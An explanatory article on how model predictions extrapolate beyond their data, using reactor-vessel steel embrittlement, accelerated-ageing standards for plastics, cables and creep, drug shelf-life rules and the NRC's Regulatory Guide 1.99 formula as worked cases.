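# Detecting when AI predictions go beyond the conditions in their data

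## What it means for a prediction to leave its data

Extrapolation is prediction for conditions that the available data do not cover. Any model fitted to past cases, from a one-line formula to a neural network, returns a number for every input, and that number looks the same whether a thousand past cases support it or none do. For example, a model trained on steel samples from nuclear reactors up to 40 years old extrapolates when engineers use it to predict the state of a reactor vessel at 80 years.

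American regulators already face such cases. US nuclear plants start with 40-year licences, and some have received two 20-year extensions, according to the Department of Energy's *THE 80 CLUB* (2026). *Georgia nuclear power plant cleared for 80-year operating life* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cleared the two Hatch units in Georgia, which began operating in 1975 and 1979, to run until the mid-2050s.

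### How neutrons embrittle a vessel

The reactor pressure vessel is the thick steel container around the nuclear fuel. Neutrons from the fuel strike atoms in the vessel wall. *Predictions and Uncertainty Estimates of Reactor Pressure Vessel Steel Embrittlement Using Machine Learning* (Jacobs, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) attributes the resulting damage mainly to tiny clusters of copper, or of manganese, nickel and silicon, which form faster under irradiation. The clusters obstruct dislocations, the line defects whose movement lets a metal bend. This makes the steel harder and more likely to crack instead of bending.

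Reactor vessel steel turns brittle when cold, and irradiation raises the temperature at which this happens. That rise is called the transition temperature shift. Laboratories measure it by breaking small notched bars of unirradiated and irradiated steel at a series of temperatures and comparing the temperatures at which the break absorbs 41 joules. A large shift matters most in an accident called pressurized thermal shock. In this accident, cold water enters a vessel that is still under pressure and puts large thermal stresses on the steel, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor Pressure Vessel Issues*. Operators cannot feasibly replace the vessel, so they have to predict the shift years ahead.

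Two quantities describe the exposure. Flux is the rate at which neutrons arrive, in neutrons per square centimetre per second, and fluence is the total number that have arrived per square centimetre. At a typical vessel flux of 3 × 10¹⁰, fluence reaches about 4 × 10¹⁹ in 40 years and about 8 × 10¹⁹ in 80.

The measurements come from plant surveillance programs and test reactors. Plant operators hang capsules of sample steel inside their vessels and periodically remove some for testing, which gives data at realistic flux. Test reactors irradiate steel much faster. One set of test-reactor samples in the database of Jacobs and colleagues reached a fluence of 1.4 × 10²⁰, more than an 80-year dose, at a flux of 3.7 × 10¹². At that flux, the dose takes little more than a year. Whether a fast dose does the same damage as a slow one depends on the steel and the fluence, and earlier studies found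 anything from a strong effect of flux to none.

### Support and four situations

The support of a data-generating process is the set of operating conditions under which it can produce cases. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) formally defines a point as belonging to the support if every neighbourhood around it, however small, has a probability above zero. Operating conditions are the measurable circumstances of a case. For vessel steel, they include temperature, flux, fluence and chemical composition.

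Nobody can observe the support, the set of input values that can occur, directly. A data set is a finite sample from it, so a region with no data may be one where cases cannot occur or one that has not been sampled yet. In *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) define extrapolation strictly, as inference outside the support, but note that the support is often unknown and hard to estimate when there are many input variables. In practice, an engineer has to judge whether the available data cover the case.

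| Situation | Example from the steel case |
|---|---|
| A sparse region inside the data | A few samples have reached this fluence at this flux |
| A new combination of familiar values | The slow flux of a power plant, with a fluence that only test reactors have reached |
| A value beyond every observed one | A fluence of 8 × 10¹⁹, when the samples stop at 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Familiar inputs whose relation to the outcome has changed | The same recorded composition and dose, but a heat treatment that left more copper free to cluster |

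Which row the 80-year vessel belongs to depends on the training data. If the model was trained only on 40-year-old vessels, the 80-year vessel's fluence is higher than any value in the data. Once the engineers add test-reactor samples, the data include that fluence, but not in combination with a low flux. With enough low-flux, high-fluence surveillance samples, the case would fall in a sparse region of the data.

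Predictions are less accurate where data are sparse, though neighbouring data help. Jacobs and colleagues trained an ensemble of ten neural networks on surveillance and test-reactor data together. On surveillance samples held out at random, the ensemble's root-mean-square error (a measure of typical error that gives large errors extra weight) was 11.6 °C overall and 15.2 °C at fluences of 6 × 10¹⁹ or more. When they trained on high-fluence samples alone, the high-fluence error rose to 20.7 °C, so the more plentiful low-fluence samples had been improving predictions there.

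New combinations of inputs are easy to overlook because checking each input's range separately does not reveal them. In *Learning to Extrapolate*, Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023) formally define this situation as one where each input is within its training support but the inputs taken jointly are not. They note that, without further assumptions, such a case can be as hard as any other outside the support. Such cases are also common. The steel model has nine inputs, and dividing each into low, medium and high gives 3⁹, or 19,683, combinations. The surveillance database has 2,048 entries, so at least 89% of the combinations are empty. Many of those may never occur in a real vessel, but *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) cites the general result that with many inputs, most new points fall outside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents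 or holes that contains all the training points.

The situations differ in which distribution has changed. Here x stands for the inputs and y for the outcome, P(x) is the distribution of inputs, and P(y|x) is the distribution of outcomes at a given input. Covariate shift means that P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same, as when a fleet ages and high-fluence vessels make up more of the cases. Concept shift means that P(y|x) changes, as in the heat-treatment example. Usage varies. *FLUXtrapolation* (2026), a benchmark on the exchange of gases between ecosystems and the air, applies "covariate shift" to any change in P(x), whether or not P(y|x) also changes. The term out-of-distribution (OOD) is broader still and covers any case from a different distribution than the training data, including cases well inside the support.

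Covariate shift can move cases outside the support of the training data, but does not always do so. If older vessels become more common, the training data still contain some examples of them. If the new vessels have a fluence that no training case could have had, the old data do not determine P(y|x) there. Chen and Xia prove that the usual measures of concept shift then become arbitrary, because one of the two relations they compare has no fixed value in that region. Data from the new region could show what the relation is, but not whether it has changed, because the old data provide nothing to compare it with.

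### Two curves through the same points

A small example with invented numbers shows why a good fit does not help. Let x be fluence in units of 10¹⁹, and suppose the shift is 12, 24, 36 and 48 °C at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4. Curve A is the straight line 12x. Curve B is 12x + 0.05(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4). The added term is zero at all four data points, so both curves fit them perfectly.

| Fluence (10¹⁹) | Curve A (°C) | Curve B (°C) |
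|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 24 | 24 |
| 3 | 36 | 36 |
| 4 | 48 | 48 |
| 6 | 72 | 78 |
| 8 | 96 | 138 |

The curves stay within 0.05 °C of each other between 1 and 4 but differ by 42 °C at 8. More measurements inside the range would hardly help tell them apart, because a single measured shift is uncertain by roughly 10 °C, and averaging that down to 0.05 °C would take 40,000 measurements at one fluence. Even then, a third curve could follow A exactly up to 4 and bend upward afterwards.

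The curve for real steel can bend in this way. In the networks' predictions for a typical plant flux, the shift levels off as the steel runs out of dissolved copper, then climbs again above a fluence of about 10¹⁹. Jacobs and colleagues attribute the climb to clusters of nickel, manganese and silicon, which form more slowly. Someone with data only from the level stretch would have had little reason to expect the climb.

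Two established embrittlement formulas, E900 and EONY, show a similar pattern. Their errors are almost equal over the whole combined database, at 23.3 and 23.0 °C, but on high-fluence surveillance samples the error is 17.8 °C for E900 and 40.5 °C for EONY. EONY is older and its developers had a smaller surveillance database, so these samples were further from its data. The overall errors are almost equal because EONY did better than E900 on some test-reactor groups.

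*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) quantifies this kind of disagreement as "extrapolation uncertainty", which is how much models that agree on the training support can differ at a given distance outside it. This uncertainty is zero on the support and grows with distance from it.

Choosing between the curves requires an assumption from outside the data. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, explain that flexible models such as neural networks build in almost no assumptions about how the data arose, so they work well within the range of the data but behave arbitrarily outside it. Pfister and Bühlmann sort the usual remedies into three kinds: assuming a fixed formula, a general property such as smoothness or steady increase, or a known mechanism. They propose assuming instead that the curve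 is nowhere steeper or flatter than it is within the data. If the measurements traced curve B between 1 and 4, where its slope runs from 11.7 to 12.3, this rule would put the shift at 8 between 94.8 and 97.2 °C. That range is narrow enough to be useful, but curve B actually reaches 138 °C. The rule holds only if no new process sets in, and judging whether one does requires knowledge of metallurgy.

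### Error bars and warnings

An error bar is usually based on the same data as the fit. The modeller sets some samples aside, measures the model's prediction errors on them, and makes the bar wide enough to cover most of those errors. The bar is then suitable for a new case if the model's error there is about as large. With a measurement scatter of 10 °C, a 95 per cent bar around curve A would extend about 20 °C either way. At a fluence of 8 it would run from 76 to 116 °C, far short of curve B.

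Jacobs and colleagues had to correct their error bars even for familiar conditions. Actual errors were about three times as large as the spread among their ten networks implied, so they rescaled the bars against test data. The prediction error was 12.2 °C when they held out random samples, but it averaged 29.3 °C when they held out whole groups of data, such as all the samples from one test reactor. Error bars sized for the random samples would therefore be less than half as long as the held-out groups require.

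The problem also occurs outside steel. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested twelve methods on seven engineering data sets, one of which required predicting the strength of concrete older than any in the training data. All the methods were set to 95 per cent coverage, meaning that the predicted interval should contain the true outcome in 95 per cent of cases. Under the most severe shifts, average coverage fell to between 40 and 75 per cent for the eleven methods that always give an interval. It averaged 46 per cent on the five data sets with values beyond the training range and 81 per cent on the two where the relation between inputs and outcome had changed, though two data sets are weak evidence about which kind of shift is worse.

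Models built from decision trees predict the same value beyond the edge of their data as they do at the edge. In one example, two such models trained on buildings with up to 25 per cent glazing predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh/m² at 40 per cent glazing, where the observed average was 25.4. Their prediction intervals also stayed at the level learned from the training data, and contained the true value in 2 to 4 per cent of cases.

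A decision aid can therefore usefully give a prediction, an uncertainty estimate and a warning as separate outputs. For the 80-year vessel, it might predict a shift of 96 °C, give an uncertainty of plus or minus 20 °C, and warn that no training sample combines the vessel's flux with its fluence. An aid may go further and abstain, which means withholding the prediction. Lawal and colleagues recommend treating abstention as a distinct outcome.

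A model's uncertainty estimate is not a reliable sign that a prediction has gone beyond the training data. Ideally, uncertainty grows away from that data until it amounts to "I don't know", as Valdenegro-Toro (2026) explains in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. The main evidence against relying on this comes from the same notes, in which a network trained on handwritten digits gave very low uncertainty for some pictures of clothing. A wide error bar is also ambiguous, because it can come from noisy measurements under familiar conditions or from a lack of any measurements. More samples of the same kind would help an engineer average out the noise, but only samples from the new conditions would fill the gap.

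A prediction that triggers a warning can still be accurate. Valdenegro-Toro calls failure outside the training set "almost guaranteed", but the steel results are more mixed. When Jacobs and colleagues withheld the whole main surveillance database from training, their model predicted it with an error of 18.2 °C, perhaps because one set of test-reactor samples covered similar fluxes and fluences. The error was 47.6 °C for another test-reactor group with high fluence at high flux.

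## How materials standards limit extrapolation

Makers of pipes, cables and steel parts often have to predict how a material will hold up over decades, which is too long to test. They use accelerated ageing, which means running shorter tests at a higher temperature, where most materials deteriorate faster, and calculating from the results how the material will hold up in normal use. Test reactors similarly age vessel steel faster by exposing it to a higher neutron flux. Standards bodies and industry groups limit how far such calculations may extend beyond the tests.

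### The Arrhenius relation

Most accelerated ageing relies on the Arrhenius equation, which relates the rate of a chemical reaction, r, to temperature:

r = A × exp(−Ea / RT)

A is a constant, R is the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. Ea is the activation energy, the barrier that molecules must overcome to react. The higher it is, the more sharply the rate rises with temperature. Dividing the rate at the test temperature, Tt, by the rate at the service temperature, Ts, gives the acceleration factor F:

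F = exp[(Ea / R) × (1/Ts − 1/Tt)]

Suppose a cable insulation survives 1,000 hours at 120 °C and will be used at 50 °C. If its activation energy is 100 kJ/mol, the acceleration factor F is about 755, so the test is equivalent to 755,000 hours of use, or about 86 years. If the activation energy is 80 kJ/mol, F is about 201 and the same test is equivalent to only about 23 years.

Engineers rarely know the activation energy well enough to choose between those answers. A typical measured value is 1.1 ± 0.1 electronvolts (eV), according to *Use, limitations and possibilities of Arrhenius based extrapolations for LTO studies* (Jacobson and Celina, 2026), a report for the Swedish research company Energiforsk. One eV is about 96.5 kJ/mol. In an extrapolation from 120 to 50 °C, an error of 0.1 eV changes the predicted life by a factor of 1.9.

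The calculation also assumes that the same process controls ageing at both temperatures. Jacobson and Celina describe several ways this assumption fails for polymers, which include plastics and rubbers. In a hot oven, oxygen can react at the surface faster than it diffuses inward, so the outside ages while the interior stays fresh. At service temperature, the material usually ages evenly. Many cable insulations also contain crystalline regions that melt between 80 and 120 °C. Polymers are less sensitive to ageing damage when melted, so a test above that range can make the material look more durable than it is. The activation energy may also fall as the temperature drops. In one neoprene cable jacket, it was 96 kJ/mol above 80 °C but about 76 kJ/mol at 25 °C.

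If the activation energy is constant at 80 kJ/mol, the equation predicts 50 years at 50 °C for a material that survives 28 days at 140 °C, three months at 120 °C, 11 months at 100 °C or four years at 80 °C. But the acceleration factor is about 660 for the shortest test and 12.5 for the longest, so an unnoticed change in the activation energy would cause a much larger error in the prediction from the 28-day test.

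### ISO 9080 for plastic pipes

ISO 9080 is an international standard for estimating the stress that a plastic pipe material can withstand long term, conventionally for 50 years at 20 °C with water inside. The factors and test data below come from the 2003 edition, as reproduced in Department of Standards Malaysia's *Plastics piping and ducting systems* (2004). The current edition is ISO's *Plastics piping and ducting systems* (2012), which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2023, so anyone applying the method should use its factors.

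The laboratory puts lengths of pipe under internal pressure at a fixed temperature and records how long each takes to leak. It needs at least 30 results at each test temperature, with at least four over 7,000 hours and at least one over 9,000 hours, a little over a year. The 2012 edition requires two or more temperatures, one of them 20 or 23 °C, with neighbouring temperatures between 10 and 50 °C apart.

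The standard also requires the hottest test to stay at least 15 °C below the melting temperature of a semi-crystalline plastic or the softening temperature of a glassy one. A laboratory therefore cannot save time by testing the material in a physical state it will never have in service.

#### Finding the knee

Plastic pipes can fail in more than one way, and the main failure mode in short tests at high stress may not be the main one after decades at low stress. On a plot of stress against failure time with logarithmic scales, each failure mode forms a roughly straight line. The point where the lines meet is called the knee.

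The standard's example data for 40 °C show how much the slope can change:

| Stress (MPa) | Recorded times (hours) | Average (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5 | 20 to 83 | about 43 |
| 11.0 | 1,114 to 1,912 | about 1,640 |
| 10.0 | 1,488 to 5,448 | about 2,840 |
| 7.5 | 10,578 to 16,920 | about 13,460 |

Lowering the stress by 4 per cent, from 11.5 to 11.0 megapascals (MPa), made the pipes last almost 40 times as long, but lowering it by 25 per cent, from 10.0 to 7.5 MPa, made them last less than five times as long. Extending a line fitted to the high-stress results out to 50 years would therefore greatly overestimate the pipe's strength.

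The analyst uses a statistical test to decide whether the data contain a knee. They first fit one straight line to all the results at a given temperature, then fit two lines that meet at a trial stress, repeating the two-line fit for trial stresses across the tested range. The best position for the knee is the trial stress that gives the lowest residual variance, a measure of the scatter that the lines don't explain. The analyst then applies an F-test to the ratio of the residual variances from the one-line and two-line fits, and accepts that there is a knee if a ratio that large would occur less than 5 per cent of the time without one.

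In the 40 °C example, a single line leaves a residual variance of 0.409, and two lines meeting at 10.6 MPa and 1,927 hours leave 0.227. The ratio of these variances is 1.80 and its probability is 4.4 per cent, so the data only just pass the test for a knee, despite the change in slope. The data would have been less informative if the laboratory had stopped early, because only six of the 25 results at stresses below the knee have times under 1,900 hours.

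#### Fitting the lines

After splitting the data at the knees, the analyst fits the following equation separately to each failure mode, using the results from all temperatures together:

log₁₀ t = c₁ + c₂/T + c₃ log₁₀ σ + c₄ (log₁₀ σ)/T

Here t is the failure time in hours, σ is the stress in megapascals, and the four constants c come from the data. The terms divided by T make this a version of the Arrhenius relation in which the activation energy can vary with stress. If the data give no clear evidence for the c₃ term, the analyst drops it. The standard allows at most four constants because extra terms could improve the fit but make the predictions less certain.

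The result is a lower prediction limit, a cautious estimate of strength at a 97.5 per cent probability level. It allows for scatter among pipes and uncertainty in the fitted constants, and the allowance grows as the prediction moves away from the test data. But the limit assumes that the fitted lines stay straight. It would not account for a knee that appears only after the tests end, so the standard separately limits the prediction time.

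#### From test hours to permitted years

The permitted time is the maximum test time multiplied by a factor. To find the maximum test time, the analyst averages the logarithms of the five longest times at one temperature, so a single long-lived sample has limited influence. The factor depends on how much hotter the test was than the temperature of the prediction. These are the values in the 2003 edition:

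| Temperature gap (°C) | Polyolefins, such as polyethylene | PVC and similar plastics |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to under 10 | none | 2.5 |
| 10 to under 15 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 15 to under 20 | 4 | 10 |
| 20 to under 25 | 6 | 25 |
| 25 to under 30 | 12 | 50 |
| 30 to under 35 | 18 | 100 |
| 35 to under 40 | 30 | 100 |
| 40 to under 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 50 or more | 100 | 100 |

In the standard's example data for 60 °C, the five longest times are 6,345, 6,841, 8,232, 15,090 and 15,911 hours. Their geometric mean is about 9,700 hours, or 1.1 years. Service at 20 °C is 40 °C cooler than the test, and the polyolefin factor for that difference is 50, so the analyst may extrapolate to about 485,000 hours, or 55 years. The limit is 20 years for service at 30 °C and less than seven years at 40 °C.

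The factors increase with the temperature gap because a hotter test ages the material further in the same time. They come from the Arrhenius relation, with an activation energy of 110 kJ/mol for polyolefins and 178 kJ/mol for PVC. The polyolefin value is deliberately low as a precaution, and the table reduces the factors further when the tests are fairly cool. For example, an activation energy of 110 kJ/mol gives an acceleration factor of about 226 between 60 and 20 °C, but the table allows only 50.

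The 2003 edition stated that extrapolation could extend to 100 years. In the 2012 edition, ISO removed every reference to lifetime and added that the method does not imply a service life. The calculated strength is meant for comparing materials and designing with them. A buried pipe may also face conditions that the laboratory never applied.

### ISO 2578 and the value of a short reach

ISO 2578 is a more general standard for how well plastics resist heat, and it allows much less extrapolation in time. The European standards committee, CEN, published the European version as *Plastics* (1998). The standard is used to find the temperature at which a plastic would keep a chosen property above a threshold, often half its initial value, for a chosen time, normally 20,000 hours (2.3 years).

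The laboratory ages samples at three or more temperatures. The property must take at least 100 hours to fall to the threshold at the hottest temperature and at least 5,000 hours at the coolest. The coolest test temperature may be no more than 25 °C above the temperature the laboratory expects as its result. For target times other than 20,000 hours, the coolest test must last at least a quarter of the target, so a 50-year prediction would need a test of 12.5 years. The standard also assumes that the plastic does not melt or undergo a similar transition anywhere in the range.

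The analyst plots the logarithm of the failure time against 1/T and checks how straight the line is. With three temperatures, another test is needed if the correlation coefficient is below 0.95. This check is weak because data that follow a gentle curve can easily pass it. Suppose a plastic's life doubles with every 10 °C of cooling, which makes such a curve on the plot. If the plastic lasts 400 hours at 140 °C, 1,600 at 120 °C and 6,400 at 100 °C, the correlation is still 0.9996.

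| Prediction | Fitted straight line | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature at which the plastic lasts 20,000 hours | 86 °C | 84 °C |
| Life at 20 °C | 1,840 years | 187 years |

In this invented example, the answer the standard permits is wrong by about 2 °C, but the same line is wrong by a factor of ten at room temperature. The time and temperature limits prevent this large error, which the correlation check does not reveal.

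### The factor of three for metal creep

Metals in boilers and turbines slowly stretch under a steady load, a process called creep, and eventually break. *Engineering Tools for Robust Creep Modeling* (Holmström, 2010) reports a working rule that predictions are reliable up to about three times the length of the longest test. A design life of 100,000 hours therefore requires tests of more than 30,000 hours, or about three and a half years. Most conventional power plants are designed for 200,000 hours, which would require more than seven and a half years of testing.

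Creep analysts use hotter tests to predict longer lives. The common Larson-Miller method combines temperature and time into a single number, T × (C + log₁₀ t), and assumes that samples under the same stress break at the same value. With the usual constant, C = 20, breaking after 4,400 hours at 650 °C is equivalent to breaking after 100,000 hours at 600 °C. With C = 25, it is equivalent to about 190,000 hours. The constant plays much the same role as the activation energy and can be just as hard to establish. Under the rule of three, a longest test of 4,400 hours would support predictions only to about 13,000 hours, whichever constant the analyst used.

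Advocates of the free temperature model, a more flexible method, claim that it can often extrapolate to ten times the test duration, and they have demonstrated this on austenitic stainless steels. A 100,000-hour prediction would then need 10,000 hours of testing instead of about 33,000. The claim is plausible for steels that keep weakening as they did in the tests. However, creep strength depends on tiny particles in the metal that form and coarsen over time, so success with one family of steels is weak evidence about another in which those particles develop differently.

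ISO 6303 (1981), a standard on the long-term strength of steels, is less rigid about long extrapolations. It gives guidance on how many samples and separate batches of steel the analyst needs, and on how to indicate the uncertainty of values from extended extrapolations. Users can then see which strengths are based on long tests.

#### Checks after the fit

Different analysts can get different strengths from the same creep data. The European Creep Collaborative Committee (ECCC) therefore developed a series of checks to apply after fitting the model, which it describes in *The Post Assessment Tests (PATs)*. It developed the checks between 1992 and 1996 using four large data sets and revised them in 2014.

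Some of the checks require the predicted curves to be physically plausible. Curves for different temperatures must not cross, merge or turn back on themselves, and their slope must stay within a set limit. Other checks compare predicted with measured breaking times, both for the whole data set and for individual batches of steel.

The last two tests check whether the extrapolation stays stable when the analyst removes some data and fits the model again. In one, the analyst randomly removes half of the results that are longer than a tenth of the maximum test time. In the other, the analyst removes the 10 per cent of results with the lowest stress at each main temperature. If the predicted strengths change a lot, they depended heavily on a few results near the edge of the data.

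A stable prediction can still be wrong. Curve A in the earlier steel example would easily pass this kind of check, because any two of its four points give the same straight line, but it would still miss the upward bend of curve B. ECCC warns that the checks do not establish whether an assessment is good or bad. An analyst may keep a model that fails a check but must justify doing so.

### Fixed thresholds for polymers in nuclear plants

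Swedish nuclear plants use a simpler limit for cables, seals and other polymer parts. Their joint testing documents cap the acceleration factor at 250 and assume an activation energy of 0.8 eV (77 kJ/mol) where the actual value is unknown. A test of 2.4 months at 127 °C can then represent 50 years at 50 °C. The documents give no source for these values. Jacobson and Celina traced them to an earlier report, which attributes them to studies of cable insulation in Swedish plants and allows a higher factor if supporting studies justify it.

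Jacobson and Celina reviewed the limit because the Swedish plants now aim to run for up to 80 years. They searched the literature and consulted specialists in Europe and the Americas. Many considered a maximum factor of 250 a fairly reasonable way to rule out the most extreme tests, but only Sweden and, to some degree, Finland appear to use a general cap. Other countries limit the test time or temperature. Some past limits were very loose. A 1974 American standard allowed 100 hours of ageing to represent 40 years, a factor of about 3,500.

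The study found little support in the data for rigid thresholds. In a large American compilation of activation energies, the average was 100 kJ/mol, and about 13 per cent of values were below the Swedish default. Among values measured below 100 °C, closer to service conditions, the average was about 82 kJ/mol and 37 per cent were below the default. Most of these low-temperature values came from measurements of oxygen consumption, which measure chemical ageing but do not directly measure loss of strength. Even so, they suggest the default is less cautious than the full compilation implies.

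Knowing the type of polymer is not enough to determine its activation energy. Reported values, all based on how far the material stretches before it breaks, ranged from 63 to 130 kJ/mol for ethylene-propylene rubber and from 66 to 269 kJ/mol for cross-linked polyethylene. Changing a single additive can turn a straight Arrhenius line into a curved one.

Organisations also disagree about what counts as a cautious default. Applied to the 1,000-hour test at 120 °C, three of the values in the study give very different lives at 50 °C:

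| Default activation energy | Who uses or supports it | Predicted life at 50 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 eV | International Atomic Energy Agency guidance | 7 years |
| 0.8 eV | Sweden and Finland | 19 years |
| 1.0 eV | One research group, for materials it knows well from parts removed from service | 68 years |

Lowering the default activation energy while keeping the acceleration factor at 250 would require hotter tests, because heat speeds up ageing less when the activation energy is lower. For service at 50 °C, reducing the default from 0.8 to 0.73 eV would raise the test temperature from 127 to 137 °C. The assumption would be more cautious, but the test would be further from service conditions and further above the melting range of common cable insulation.

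For this reason, Jacobson and Celina recommend changing the limits together. For unknown materials, they propose an activation energy of about 70 kJ/mol (0.73 eV), a maximum acceleration factor of 100, a maximum test temperature of 120 °C, and tests at two temperatures. A 50-year prediction would then need at least six months of testing. They consider the current Swedish test suitable where failure would matter little, but a weak basis for decisions about critical parts.

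The standards' limits are still general defaults, and 120 °C is at the top of the melting range for some insulation. A prediction would be better supported by long tests and a calculation of how wrong the assumptions would have to be for it to fail. An earlier American study did this for a chlorinated polyethylene with a measured activation energy of 112 kJ/mol above 109 °C. Extrapolating the Arrhenius line gave a life of about 1,300 years at 50 °C. The result is useful even if that figure is wrong, because for the life to fall to 100 years, the average activation energy between 109 and 50 °C would have to drop to about 66 kJ/mol, which the researchers considered unrealistic.

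### The limit on medicine shelf life

Drug makers face the same problem on a shorter timescale, since they want to sell a medicine before they have stored it for its whole shelf life. In its 2003 guideline Q1E, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together medicines regulators and drug companies, capped how far they could extrapolate. For medicines kept at room temperature, a company with favourable results could propose a shelf life of up to twice the period covered by its long-term data, but no more than 12 months beyond it. A company with 12 months of data could therefore propose a shelf life of up to 24 months, and one with 24 months of data could propose up to 36.

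The cap was lower if the medicine changed significantly in the accelerated test. If the medicine remained stable at an intermediate temperature, the company could propose a shelf life of at most one and a half times the long-term test period, and no more than six months beyond that period. If it also changed significantly at the intermediate temperature, the company could not extrapolate at all. In April 2025, ICH published a draft of a single guideline to replace Q1E and its other guidelines on stability testing.

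### Law, guidance and voluntary standards

None of these numerical limits is itself a law, but some American rules on reactor embrittlement are federal regulations. National regulators adopt ICH guidelines and apply them as guidance when they review a medicine. ISO standards are voluntary unless a regulator or a contract makes them binding, and the Department of Standards Malaysia states this for its national version of ISO 9080. CEN's *Plastics piping and ducting systems* (2012) required standards bodies in 33 countries to adopt ISO 9080 as a national standard, but this obligation does not apply to pipe makers.

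A voluntary method can still affect what people build. According to the engineering firm ERA, European industry agreed on creep strengths for many materials through the ECCC's work, which were then recommended for European standards or included in them. Swedish nuclear plants must show that certain safety equipment would still work in an accident at the end of its qualified life, but the factor of 250 comes from the plants' own documents.

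The limits also differ greatly in how much testing they require for a 50-year prediction:

| Limit | Minimum test time | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish limit for nuclear-plant polymers | 2.4 months | Industry requirement |
| Proposal by Jacobson and Celina | 6 months | Research recommendation |
| ISO 9080 (2003), polyolefin tested 40 °C above service temperature | 1 year | Voluntary standard |
| ISO 2578 | 12.5 years | Voluntary standard |
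| Factor of three for metal creep | 16.7 years | Working rule |

Much of the difference between the limits comes from how they treat test temperature. The first three allow longer extrapolation from a hotter test because they use the Arrhenius relation to convert temperature into time. ISO 2578 and the creep rule compare the predicted time directly with the test time, so raising the temperature does not allow a longer prediction. These two limits require much longer tests, but an error in the activation energy does less harm.

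In every case, the standards limit extrapolation according to the available data, not how closely a model fits them. Replacing the pipe regression with a neural network would not permit a longer extrapolation, because the longest test would still be the same length. Extrapolation also depends on the material continuing to age by the same mechanism, which is why the standards have analysts check for knees (abrupt changes in slope) and keep tests below melting points. These precautions can reveal a change in mechanism only if it occurs within the tested range.

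## A reactor steel formula used beyond its data

US nuclear plants predict the embrittlement of their reactor vessels with a formula from the NRC's *Radiation Embrittlement of Reactor Vessel Materials* (1988), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.99, Revision 2. The standards for pipes and creep tie the length of a prediction to the length of the tests, but this guide gives the ranges in which its formula applies. Plant owners who go outside those ranges are asked to submit data. For fluence, the stated range turned out to extend well beyond what the data could support.

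Owners may use another method if they can justify it, because a regulatory guide is not a law. In practice, according to *Impacts of Embrittlement on Reactor Pressure Vessel Integrity from a Risk-Informed Perspective*, a report by NRC staff (Rudland, Hiser and colleagues, 2022), all of them use this one to set their pressure-temperature limits, which cap the pressure in the vessel at each temperature as it heats up or cools down. The same formula is binding under the federal regulation on pressurized thermal shock, which includes it.

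### How the formula works

The formula has four inputs: the steel's copper content, its nickel content, the fluence, and whether the metal is a weld or base metal (a plate or forging). The result is an adjusted reference temperature, a cautious estimate of where the irradiated steel turns brittle:

adjusted reference temperature = initial reference temperature + shift + margin

The initial reference temperature describes the steel before irradiation. The shift is the 41-joule transition temperature shift introduced earlier:

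shift = CF × f^(0.28 − 0.10 log₁₀ f)

CF is the chemistry factor, which engineers look up in a table of copper and nickel contents. For a plate with 0.14 per cent copper and 0.60 per cent nickel, CF is 100 °F. An owner who knows nothing about the plate's composition must assume 0.35 per cent copper and 1.0 per cent nickel, which raises CF to 272 °F. The rest of the equation is the fluence factor, in which f is the fluence in units of 10¹⁹ neutrons per square centimetre. Fluence falls with depth and, according to the guide, is about 62 per cent of the surface value two inches into the wall.

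For the plate with a chemistry factor of 100 °F, the equation gives these shifts:

| Fluence (10¹⁹) | Fluence factor | Predicted shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 42 °F (23 °C) |
| 1 | 1.00 | 100 °F (56 °C) |
| 4 | 1.36 | 136 °F (75 °C) |
| 8 | 1.48 | 148 °F (82 °C) |
| 10 | 1.51 | 151 °F (84 °C) |

The predicted shift grows by only 9 per cent as the fluence rises from about 4 at 40 years to about 8 at 80 years. It peaks at a fluence of 25, and beyond that the formula predicts that more radiation makes the steel less brittle.

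The margin allows for error in the other two terms:

margin = 2 × √(σᵢ² + σₛ²)

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of the initial reference temperature and σₛ is that of the shift. The guide sets σₛ at 28 °F for welds and 17 °F for base metal, though σₛ need not exceed half the predicted shift. If the initial value were known exactly, the margin would be 56 °F (31 °C) for a weld and 34 °F (19 °C) for a plate. The example plate's margin would be the same at a fluence of 8 as at 1, whereas the prediction limit in ISO 9080 widens as the prediction moves away from the tests.

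#### The data and the stated limits

The NRC blended formulas from two 1984 studies of surveillance samples from commercial reactors, one by G. L. Guthrie and the other by G. R. Odette and colleagues. Guthrie's study used 177 data points. The 28 and 17 °F figures are the standard deviations of Guthrie's fitted formulas, so they measure how closely those formulas matched the samples available in the early 1980s.

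The guide limits the formula to certain grades of steel and a nominal irradiation temperature of 550 °F (288 °C). The formula has no input for temperature, although cooler steel suffers more damage from the same dose. The guide therefore tells engineers to assume greater embrittlement below 525 °F (274 °C) and to justify any correction "by reference to actual data". Owners should also submit data if the copper content, nickel content or fluence is beyond the range of the guide's tables and graph.

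The graph of the fluence factor extends to 10²⁰. An 80-year vessel with a fluence of 8 × 10¹⁹ is therefore within the stated range, so under the guide its owner does not need to provide supporting data for that fluence. A limit based on the fluences of the 177 samples would have been more useful than one based on where the curve ended.

### Where the predictions fall short

By the 2022 staff report, engineers had far more data. ASTM International, a standards body, had collected 1,878 measurements of the shift from power reactors in 13 countries. NRC staff compared the 1988 formula with these measurements and found that it underpredicts embrittlement starting at a fluence of about 3 × 10¹⁹, and that the error grows as fluence rises. The error becomes statistically significant at 6 × 10¹⁹.

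The evidence is clear only for base metal. Rudland and colleagues had too few samples to draw a conclusion about welds at high fluence, although welds are the limiting material in about half of US vessels. The formula's stated uncertainty was also too small. About 19 per cent of the measurements fell more than two standard deviations from the prediction, compared with about 5 per cent expected under a normal distribution.

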